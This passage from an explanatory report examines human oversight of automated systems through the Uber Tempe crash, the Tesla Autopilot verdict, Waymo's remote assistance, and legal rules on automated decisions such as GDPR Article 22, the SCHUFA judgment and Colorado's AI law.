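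Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, emphasised Uber's role, although the order of that list could suggest it was secondary. According to Insurance Journal, he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

### The six jobs in Tempe

1. Deciding which outputs need a human. Uber left ordinary driving to the software and the hardest emergency stops to the driver. The human therefore had the rarest task and very little time to do it.
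2. Building the controls. Taking over was easy, because the driver could brake, steer, accelerate or push down a red knob. But the car gave no warning during the one-second wait, and nothing in it reacted when the driver looked away. Drivers also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which took their eyes off the road.
3. Choosing, training and empowering the overseer. This was Uber's best work. Drivers trained for at least three weeks, practised with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, and had full authority to take control. In autumn 2017, however, Uber cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.
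4. Running the reviews. The review consisted of watching the road, and Vasquez often didn't. Uber did regularly study footage from the outward-facing cameras, to improve its software.
5. Checking whether the reviews catch errors. A camera also recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely watched that footage, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Even so, in under a year they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, of whom they retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage.
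6. Setting and enforcing a minimum. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that staff had company values to follow instead, such as "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter". Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving cars met only twice, and the state collected no safety information from the companies.

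Arizona required less of companies that tested their cars with a driver on board. An order the governor issued 17 days before the crash required a company to confirm in writing that its cars met a few basic conditions, but only if it tested them with nobody inside. Uber always had a driver on board, so it submitted nothing, and the state did not ask what that driver would be doing.

### Why knowledge and control were not enough

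Uber knew about the danger of pedestrians crossing mid-road. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its drivers routinely encountered such pedestrians, and its trainers prepared drivers for them. But its engineers had written software that didn't account for them.

Uber could also have fixed the problems. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo which system would take priority, and then switched Volvo's braking back on. It had also removed the one-second wait and put two people in each car. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

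Uber had nobody with both a reason to insist on these precautions and the power to do so. A separate deployer could have refused to put its staff in a car with the emergency braking turned off, and a separate builder could have required its customer to watch the drivers. Because Uber was both builder and deployer, it would have paid for every precaution itself and had to answer to nobody for leaving one out. A strong internal safety department might have insisted on the precautions, but Uber had given the duties of safety manager to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. After the crash, it moved safety and training into a department independent of the development and testing teams.

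A second company doesn't guarantee a check, however. Volvo had enabled Uber to design the car so that Volvo's own braking would switch off.

The task was also badly suited to one person. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, so she had good reason to expect nothing to happen on the next lap. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, saw the same complacency in Uber's managers, who dropped the second crew member when testing seemed to be going well.

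That second person had spent much of the time logging events on a laptop, and so could not watch the road full-time. The bigger loss was probably the check they provided on the overseer, since few people would stream a television show beside a colleague whom the company encouraged to report them. Cutting the crew removed that check just when the software's limits made the overseer more important.

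Checking the footage would have been cheap. Uber had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching ten minutes of footage per driver each week would have taken

254 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 42 hours,

or less than three hours for each supervisor. If Vasquez's earlier shifts were anything like her last, a single sample would probably have exposed the problem.

### Prosecutors clear the company and charge the driver

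The local prosecutor's office in Maricopa County had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber on what Jones Day (2019) describes as a public safety campaign. It passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County, whose attorney replied, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

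The case then went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer argued Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

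### Was the driver a moral crumple zone?

The person nearest the machine was convicted of a crime and the company that designed the arrangement was not, which fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Uber still paid a settlement, lost its permission to test in Arizona and received severe public criticism from a federal agency.

But a moral crumple zone also requires that the person had little control over the failure, and the case against Vasquez is strong. She had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view. She had been through the training and knew that Uber banned phones, and Arizona law forbids watching a video display while driving. She only had to look up, unlike the captain of the USS John McCain, who lacked facts that a poor display had obscured. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article for the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected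 to respond instantly in her situation. Nobody relying on the car's alert could have, but her job was to watch the road, which would have given her at least two seconds to respond.

Vasquez's lawyers disputed what she was looking at, saying that the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. If so, Uber's communications may have contributed to the distraction. However, Vasquez had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, and the tablet's records show that she had not been using it. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial settled the matter.

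Vasquez broke a clear duty, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But Uber chose to have her work alone, turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, designed the silent one-second wait and left the footage unwatched. Those decisions made a lapse more likely and more dangerous, and any driver who replaced her would have faced the same conditions. Clearing Uber of criminal liability may still have been correct, because bad management is often not a crime. For the same reason, criminal law is a poor way to make a company run oversight properly. Polk also didn't explain her decision, so it gave other companies no guidance on what would count as criminal.

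### What happened to the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations to four organisations. The outcomes below come from comments it filed in 2021 and from its pages *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. NHTSA is the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Outcome |
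|---|---|---|
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had acquired the unit |
| Arizona | Require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for crashes and inattentive drivers | Awaiting a response in April 2026 |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | Awaiting a response in April 2026 |
| NHTSA | Require every company that tests to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, response unacceptable |
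| NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how companies monitor their drivers | Open, response unacceptable |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell all states about the crash and urge them to adopt the measures proposed for Arizona | Closed in December 2020, action acceptable |

Uber did the most, and it made many of its changes before the NTSB published its findings, though it had expected the full safety management system to take until 2024. Arizona's failure to reply is harder to excuse, since the NTSB had asked for replies within 90 days.

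NHTSA (2020) said it refused because it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the safety information in such reports, and because it thought voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. The lack of consensus is a fair objection to grading how well software recognises pedestrians, but a weak one to asking how a company supervises its drivers. An inspector can ask how much driver footage the supervisors watched last month without an agreed measure of machine perception.

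NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. NTSB (2021) warned that this division may not suit a test car, where it can be unclear whether the computer or the human is in control. Uber ran the car and the driver as one system, but no public body was responsible for judging whether the two worked together.

Pennsylvania found a workable approach in guidance that its transport department published in July 2018. Officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. A company that wants a permit must explain how it will deal with tired or inattentive drivers, and if it wants to use a single driver on roads with limits above 25 mph, it must show that the driver will get enhanced training. Permits were voluntary, but by late 2019 all six companies testing in the state had one, and the department had asked each of them for more information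 or clarification before granting it. Under this approach, called management-based regulation, each company proposed its own way to keep drivers alert and the state asked questions about it.

In 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing, Sumwalt testified in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019). The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that state approaches still vary, with limited guidance from NHTSA. Whether anyone outside a company examines how it supervises its test drivers therefore depends largely on where it tests.

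## Tesla and Waymo: the customer as overseer and the company as overseer

Uber employed the person who was supposed to watch its test car. Tesla leaves that job to its customers on ordinary journeys. Its driver assistance system, Autopilot, steers and controls the speed, while the customer, who needs no special training, sits in the car and can brake. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. When a car sends a request for help, it goes to Waymo's own staff, who have passed the company's checks but may be thousands of miles away.

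### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S he had owned for about three months. He had Autopilot on and was talking to an airline on his phone. When he dropped the phone and reached down for it, the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

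Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on before the trial. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee had overridden the limit with the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed a notice that the cruise control would not brake. The car's sensors then detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. (The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes.) Autopilot shut itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before impact.

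At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second. McGee accepted that if he had been watching, he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds before reaching it. The alert came about 150 feet before impact, so a driver who took one second to react would have had about 60 feet left to brake. Like Uber's car, the Tesla depended on a person who was already watching the road.

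McGee knew that this was his job. Each time he switched on the steering function, the car displayed an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. He testified that he, not the car, had to react to stop signs, but that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla had a record of how badly McGee supervised Autopilot. The car used force on the steering wheel as a rough sign of attention and sounded warnings when it detected too little force. A driver who ignored the warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. McGee got 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. But Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a strikeout lasted only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee frequently pulled over to do this, then continued with Autopilot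 on. He had already received one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash, and one more warning chime would have given him another.

He was also on a road the steering function was not meant for. Tesla's owner's manual limited it to highways and limited-access roads, but the company let drivers use it on two-lane county roads as well. After an earlier fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to get better at sensing whether the driver was paying attention, but Tesla, one of the six, did not respond.

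### The verdict and the appeal

Benavides's estate and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at about 129 million dollars, of which Tesla owes its share:

0.33 × 129 ≈ 42.6 million dollars.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. The verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot accident, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

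Earlier juries had sided with Tesla, which won two trials in 2023. Afterwards, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith said that jurors still focused on the human in the driver's seat as the place "where the buck stops" (Carrier Management, 2023).

The victims in this case were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes instead kill the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing. The same design weakness can therefore cost Tesla 243 million dollars or nothing, depending on who dies, which makes lawsuits an unreliable way to get a builder to support its overseers.

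Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to throw out the judgment. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla owes, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

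Tesla has settled several similar cases before they reached a jury. One concerned a Model S that hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. The terms are confidential, so other carmakers learn little from them about what a court would expect.

### Was it fair to blame Tesla?

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, makes the best case for Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that the car lacked three safeguards: geofencing, which would have blocked Autopilot on that road; a camera to monitor the driver's attention; and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The groups reply that none of these was standard in 2019, that buyers didn't expect them, and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. They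 add that a company that can lose $243 million for offering one safety feature without three others may decide to offer none.

That argument works best against the third safeguard, because a car that brakes for things beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. It works less well against geofencing, which would only have enforced Tesla's own manual. One of the plaintiffs' experts said Tesla already had the technology for geofencing.

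Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped him from speeding. Other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Bloom still let the jury decide, because a crash can have more than one substantial cause and there was evidence that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent.

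Both sides agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Over the preceding three months, Tesla was better placed, because only Tesla could have shut him out of Autopilot for longer after a strikeout or blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads. It is therefore reasonable to split the fault between them, although the size of the punitive award is a separate question that depends on Florida law. The split also fits Obidzinski and Oytana's model, because McGee expected too much of the car.

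### An overseer whose attention the builder can measure

A company that sells diagnostic software usually can't tell whether a particular radiologist has stopped looking at the scans, but Tesla could tell that McGee wasn't watching the road because his car kept detecting it. After twenty strikeouts, another was hard to call unforeseeable. According to Bloom's order, Tesla recorded his misuse but did not change his behaviour, give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

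Tesla could have remedied this inexpensively, for example by suspending Autopilot for a week after every fifth strikeout. McGee averaged about one strikeout every four days, so he would have lost the feature within three weeks of buying the car, and again several times before the crash. Tesla announced a similar remedy in a December 2023 recall, after an investigation by NHTSA. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the recall's software would "probably" have suspended McGee by the day of the crash.

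McGee's case was not rare. NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls on the driver's attention were too weak for a system whose strong control over the car encouraged drivers to trust it. The agency's summary of the investigation, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, covers about two million cars and lists 467 crashes and 14 deaths. Those figures don't show how many of the crashes would have happened without Autopilot, but they do show that inattentive supervision was a pattern the builder could see across its customers.

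However, the verdict gives carmakers a reason not to measure drivers' attention, because a carmaker that never measures it has no list of strikeouts for a jury to read. Electrek reports that in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. If liability discourages measurement, a regulator has good reason to require it, along with access to the results.

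The case gives firmer support for requiring a builder to monitor and restrict the customers who oversee its system than for requiring it to train them. Bloom accepted there was evidence that letting people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads "without any training" was unreasonably dangerous, but she excluded one expert's opinion that Tesla's training was insufficient.

### How a Waymo car asks for help

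Waymo has no customer to monitor in this way, because its passengers have no part in the driving. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on 17 February, the company describes what its remote assistance agents do. An exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The car meets something that its software cannot settle, perhaps a road that a delivery van has half blocked, and sends a specific question to an agent.
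2. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way if the agent works in the United States and 250 if the agent is abroad. Both figures are medians.
3. The agent studies the situation and replies with information or advice.
4. The software uses the advice or rejects it, and carries on driving.

The car can override the agent, although under the EU's AI Act a human overseer should be able to override the machine. The agents also don't watch the cars between requests, so they won't notice a dangerous manoeuvre that the software rates as safe. A separate team, based only in the United States, handles harder events such as collisions and coordination with emergency services.

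About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars give more than 400,000 rides a week. These numbers put a ceiling on how much help the cars can be getting:

70 × 168 hours × 60 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride.

Even if every agent worked without a break, they would have less than two minutes for the average ride. Supervision as close as McGee was supposed to provide would need at least one person for every moving car. But the two-minute limit doesn't show how many questions the cars send, since an agent might answer six in a minute.

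The car's ability to reject advice is also a limited safeguard, because the car requests help when its software is uncertain and therefore least able to detect a wrong answer. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### Seven companies answer a senator

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies that run automated vehicles. He asked how often their remote agents step in, where the agents work, what qualifications they have, how long the signal takes and how the companies protect the connection from hackers. The answers are in his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In the table, a dash means the report gives no figure.

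| Company | Where the agents work | Driving licence | Average one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | US | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | US | US | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | US | US, except a few agents with a disability | 300 to the agent, 80 back | – |
| Nuro | US | US | 200 | – |
| Tesla | US | US | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
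| Waymo | Half abroad, including in the Philippines | Local licence for agents abroad | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | – |
| Zoox | US | US | – | 333 |

All seven companies refused to say how often agents help the cars. This is the most serious gap, because the number would show how much the cars depend on people and whether that is changing. Tesla's refusal matters most because its agents can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, while the other companies' agents generally only advise.

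The companies replied that their vehicles can drive safely without remote help and would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Several said that a car that loses contact with its agent will typically pull over. Waymo argued that network quality matters more than distance.

Markey's office counters that Waymo's own figures show a longer delay from abroad, which is true, but the difference is small. At 30 mph a car travels 44 feet a second, so an extra 100 milliseconds for a signal to or from the agent adds about four feet of travel. The car travels 220 feet if the agent takes five seconds to understand the scene. The agent's location would matter much more for remote driving, where research that Markey's office cites suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. No study or federal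 standard has set a delay limit for remote advice.

The criticism of the licences is stronger, because traffic rules differ between countries and an agent has to know the local ones. Waymo checks its agents' driving histories and criminal records and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. None of those checks shows that someone in Manila knows when cars in Texas must stop for a school bus. The senator's office asks whether the agent in the school bus case held an American licence, but does not know the answer. A US licence is only a rough substitute for a test on the questions that cars send. The senator's office does not compare how the companies train their agents, which would be more informative than either the licence or the delay.

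It also proposes no detailed rules, but it says that requirements should be stricter for cars with no safety driver and that policymakers should make remote operations meet "clear safety benchmarks" before the companies expand. The first benchmark could simply require companies to report how many requests remote agents receive per thousand miles and how often their answers were wrong. Only the companies have those records, and no federal standard requires them to publish any.

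### Britain assigns responsibility by who is driving

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility for McGee's crash six years after it happened. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would settle much of who is responsible before a car goes on the road. The Act follows the principle that when a self-driving feature is on, legal accountability should move from the person in the driving seat to whoever controls the driving system. The law firm HFW traces this principle to a joint report that recommended the reform.

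Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The Act also creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits in the vehicle and is in a position to control it but is not doing so.

| What is switched on | Who is in the vehicle | Who is responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance that needs constant supervision | A driver | The driver |
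| A self-driving feature that needs a user-in-charge | Someone able to take over | The self-driving entity, until that person takes control |
| A self-driving feature that needs no user-in-charge | Passengers, goods or nobody | The self-driving entity; a licensed operator oversees the journey |

In the middle row, the user is protected from criminal liability for the way the car drives, with some exceptions. When the user needs to take over, the car must signal this clearly with a "transition demand", as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. How much time the demand allows will be crucial, because a user who may legally stop watching needs longer than a driver who should have been watching all along. If a builder could hand over control 1.65 seconds before a crash, it would have the same protection as the makers of the autopilot on Air France Flight 447.

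The bottom row describes a service like Waymo's. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes that one organisation can be both the self-driving entity and the operator, or two can share the roles. A company that takes both would concentrate power as Uber did in Tempe, but it would need authorisation for the vehicle and a licence for the oversight, so an outside body could examine how it supports its remote staff.

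The Act would have helped McGee very little. Autopilot required him to supervise constantly, so he would still have been the driver and criminally liable. The Act does address one complaint in his case by making it an offence to market a vehicle in ways likely to confuse people about what it can do. Bloom thought the name "Autopilot" might confuse people this way. Tesla's own survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, believed the car could drive itself.

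Most of this is not yet in force. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to implement the whole Act in 2027, and Carrilho's summary, updated in September 2026, gives the same target.

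### Speed and training

An overseer can prevent a crash only if

signal delay + time to notice + time to decide and act < time until the harm.

The driver or agent has some influence over the second and third terms. The builder decides much of the rest, including how early the car warns, whether it can slow down while it waits for an answer, and whether it brakes by itself when nobody responds. McGee had 11 seconds if he was watching and 1.65 seconds if he relied on the alert. Waymo can use agents who take several seconds to reply only because its cars are meant to stop safely without them. When there is less time, a better overseer could achieve less, and more of the responsibility has to belong to whoever designed the car's behaviour in those seconds.

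A company can also train its own staff more easily than its customers. Uber could select, train and dismiss its drivers, and Waymo can do the same with its agents. Tesla sells to anyone who can buy the car, and no one is going to run a course like Uber's for two million owners. For people it cannot train, a builder can instead make the task easier, restrict where they attempt it, and take the feature away from those who keep failing.

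A regulator could fill some of the gap by adding the supervision of automated systems to the driving test. That would be worthwhile, but a test taken once would soon be out of date, because a software update can change what the driver has to watch for. The test also wouldn't have revealed the problem with McGee, who got 23 strikeouts even though he could have answered every question about his duties correctly.

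## Credit scores and dismissed drivers: when the deployer's review is nominal

Someone who reviews a loan application or a decision to dismiss a worker usually has much more time than an overseer in a moving car, who may have only seconds to act. The main danger is that the review changes nothing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, addresses this danger by giving people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

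An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can generally give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

As Green observed, an organisation can avoid a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything the software recommends. It then needs no exception to the ban and owes the people affected less information about how the software works.

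Article 22 places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it doesn't give the builder and the deployer separate duties, so when two companies contribute to a decision, a court may have to work out which of them made it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German company, sells scores that predict how likely consumers are to repay their debts. It compares each person with others who share certain characteristics and assumes they will behave alike. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong.

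SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it had used and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

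The Court set out three conditions and found that all of them were met:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

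The score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have the information, so OQ could be left without an explanation of her low score.

### What moves to the builder

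After the judgment, a credit agency in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only under one of the three exceptions. It must also give people meaningful information about the logic of the scoring and provide a human who can intervene. The case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law supplied an exception. The court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how scores are used, not how they are calculated.

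Adding a human at the agency solves only part of OQ's problem. A SCHUFA employee could delete a debt she never owed and recalculate her score, which the bank can't do. But only the bank can lend her the money, or take account of a new job that SCHUFA doesn't know about. An applicant may therefore need a human at both companies, and the judgment doesn't release the bank from its own duties.

The agency's duty also depends on how its customers use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog by legal scholars, points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of that use. Suppose one bank refuses 98 percent of applicants with low scores, while another interviews them all and lends to a third. SCHUFA would calculate the score the same way for both, but might be making automated decisions only about the first bank's applicants. It may not know which bank is which, so to be safe,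 an agency has to provide a human reviewer for every applicant or ask its customers how they use the scores.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that bank staff defer to the score, and the Court didn't examine how carefully they read each file. A bank could find out whether its staff defer by using the test the EDPS suggests, in which they judge some old applications with the score hidden. If, for example, they refused 980 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants when they could see the score, and 700 of the same applicants when they couldn't, the score would account for 280 of the refusals. If they refused about 980 either way, they would have reached much the same result without SCHUFA's score.

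The judgment probably doesn't apply to every builder. SCHUFA is a controller because it holds data on consumers and calculates each score itself. A company that only sells scoring software to a bank, which runs it on its own customers' data, does not normally decide anything about a particular applicant. The duty therefore moves to whoever produces the score, which may not be the company that wrote the software.

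### Uber's fraud reviewers

Uber both built and deployed the software that flagged drivers on its European platform for suspected fraud. Four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated sued in Amsterdam, arguing that software had in effect dismissed them.

Uber replied that its staff had made the decisions. The software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and a specialised team then investigated. Two members of that team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and under Uber's protocols they were to consider facts beyond the software's output. As Uber described it, this process was much like the AI Act's two-person rule for face matches. The district court accepted the description as evidence of "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

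On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Krakow was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures showing how often the team spoke to a blocked driver before making a final decision. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, says Uber also had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome for these three.

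The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which the court found enough to make actual human involvement plausible. An interview can reveal facts that the software didn't have, such as a closed road that explains a long detour, and it lets the driver dispute the accusation before the decision is made. BDK Advokati concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

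But an interview can also be a formality, so figures on reversals would have been better evidence. If the Krakow team had cleared 200 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged, it would have been hard to call its work symbolic. Uber was free to collect such figures, and the ruling gives other companies a good reason to do so, because a court may treat an undocumented review as if it never happened.

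### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch Data Protection Authority later fined Uber for decisions in which it found a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine is 824,990,000 euros, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case. Uber's software deactivated some drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Even a temporary block counted as significant, because a blocked driver cannot earn money on the platform.

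Uber disputes the Dutch regulator's decision of 17 August and plans to appeal. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes the company as saying that its policies include human reviews and ways to challenge a suspension. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that temporary ones were usually brief.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine by that number gives about 6.5 million euros per driver, but the comparison is unfair because the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022, includes temporary suspensions, and also concerns Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. The authority based the amount on Uber's turnover, which makes sense if the aim is to deter a large company.

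A company that wants to know what a proper review looks like can learn more from the 2023 ruling than from the fine, because the fine concerns decisions that, in the authority's view, nobody reviewed. The fine mainly shows how slowly a regulator can act. More than 170 drivers complained to CNIL through a French human rights group in 2020, and the decision came six years later, while a driver who loses an account needs a competent reviewer within a week.

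Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, an article for a training company, concludes that the duty under Article 22 belongs to whoever decides about the person, and that no contract can move human involvement to a supplier. This is right for an employer that licenses software to rate its own staff. The SCHUFA judgment complicates it, because a supplier whose score determines the outcome can itself be required to provide human involvement, whatever the contract says.

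A class action now before the Dutch courts tests whether Article 22 suits small, very frequent decisions. The Dutch foundation WIE International argues in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, that Uber also breaks the rule when its software sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses who is offered it. The foundation's economists estimate that 48 percent of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of 7,508 euros a year. No court has ruled on these claims. If the foundation is right, adding a reviewer would hardly help, because nobody could consider each ride before it is offered. Checking a month of fares for unfair patterns would protect drivers better, but Article 22 applies to individual decisions.

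### A British definition

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The government can add detail through regulations.

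The reference to profiling fits cases like SCHUFA's, where a bank employee may do little more than pass on the result of a profile. But the definition doesn't specify how much reliance on profiling is too much, and it doesn't mention the reviewer's time, training or authority. A British court considering the reviews by Uber's Krakow team would have to decide these points itself.

The Act also changed what happens when a company fails the test. It generally permits automated decisions, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. This protects people less than a prohibition would, but it may make companies more honest. A lender that admits no human was involved no longer needs to find an exception, so it has less reason to pay somebody to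 sign refusals without reading them.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 that required deployers to let people appeal against harmful decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Where technically feasible, the appeal had to include human review, even if no person had reviewed the original decision before it was made.

That law never took effect. In 2025 legislators postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and a federal lawsuit followed, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. LawFuel reports that the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the law, and that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement while the AI company xAI prepared a request to block the law. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays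 it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps human review and defines it more fully than the British Act does. The deployer designates a reviewer who has authority to approve, change or override the decision and who

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
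- has training for the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

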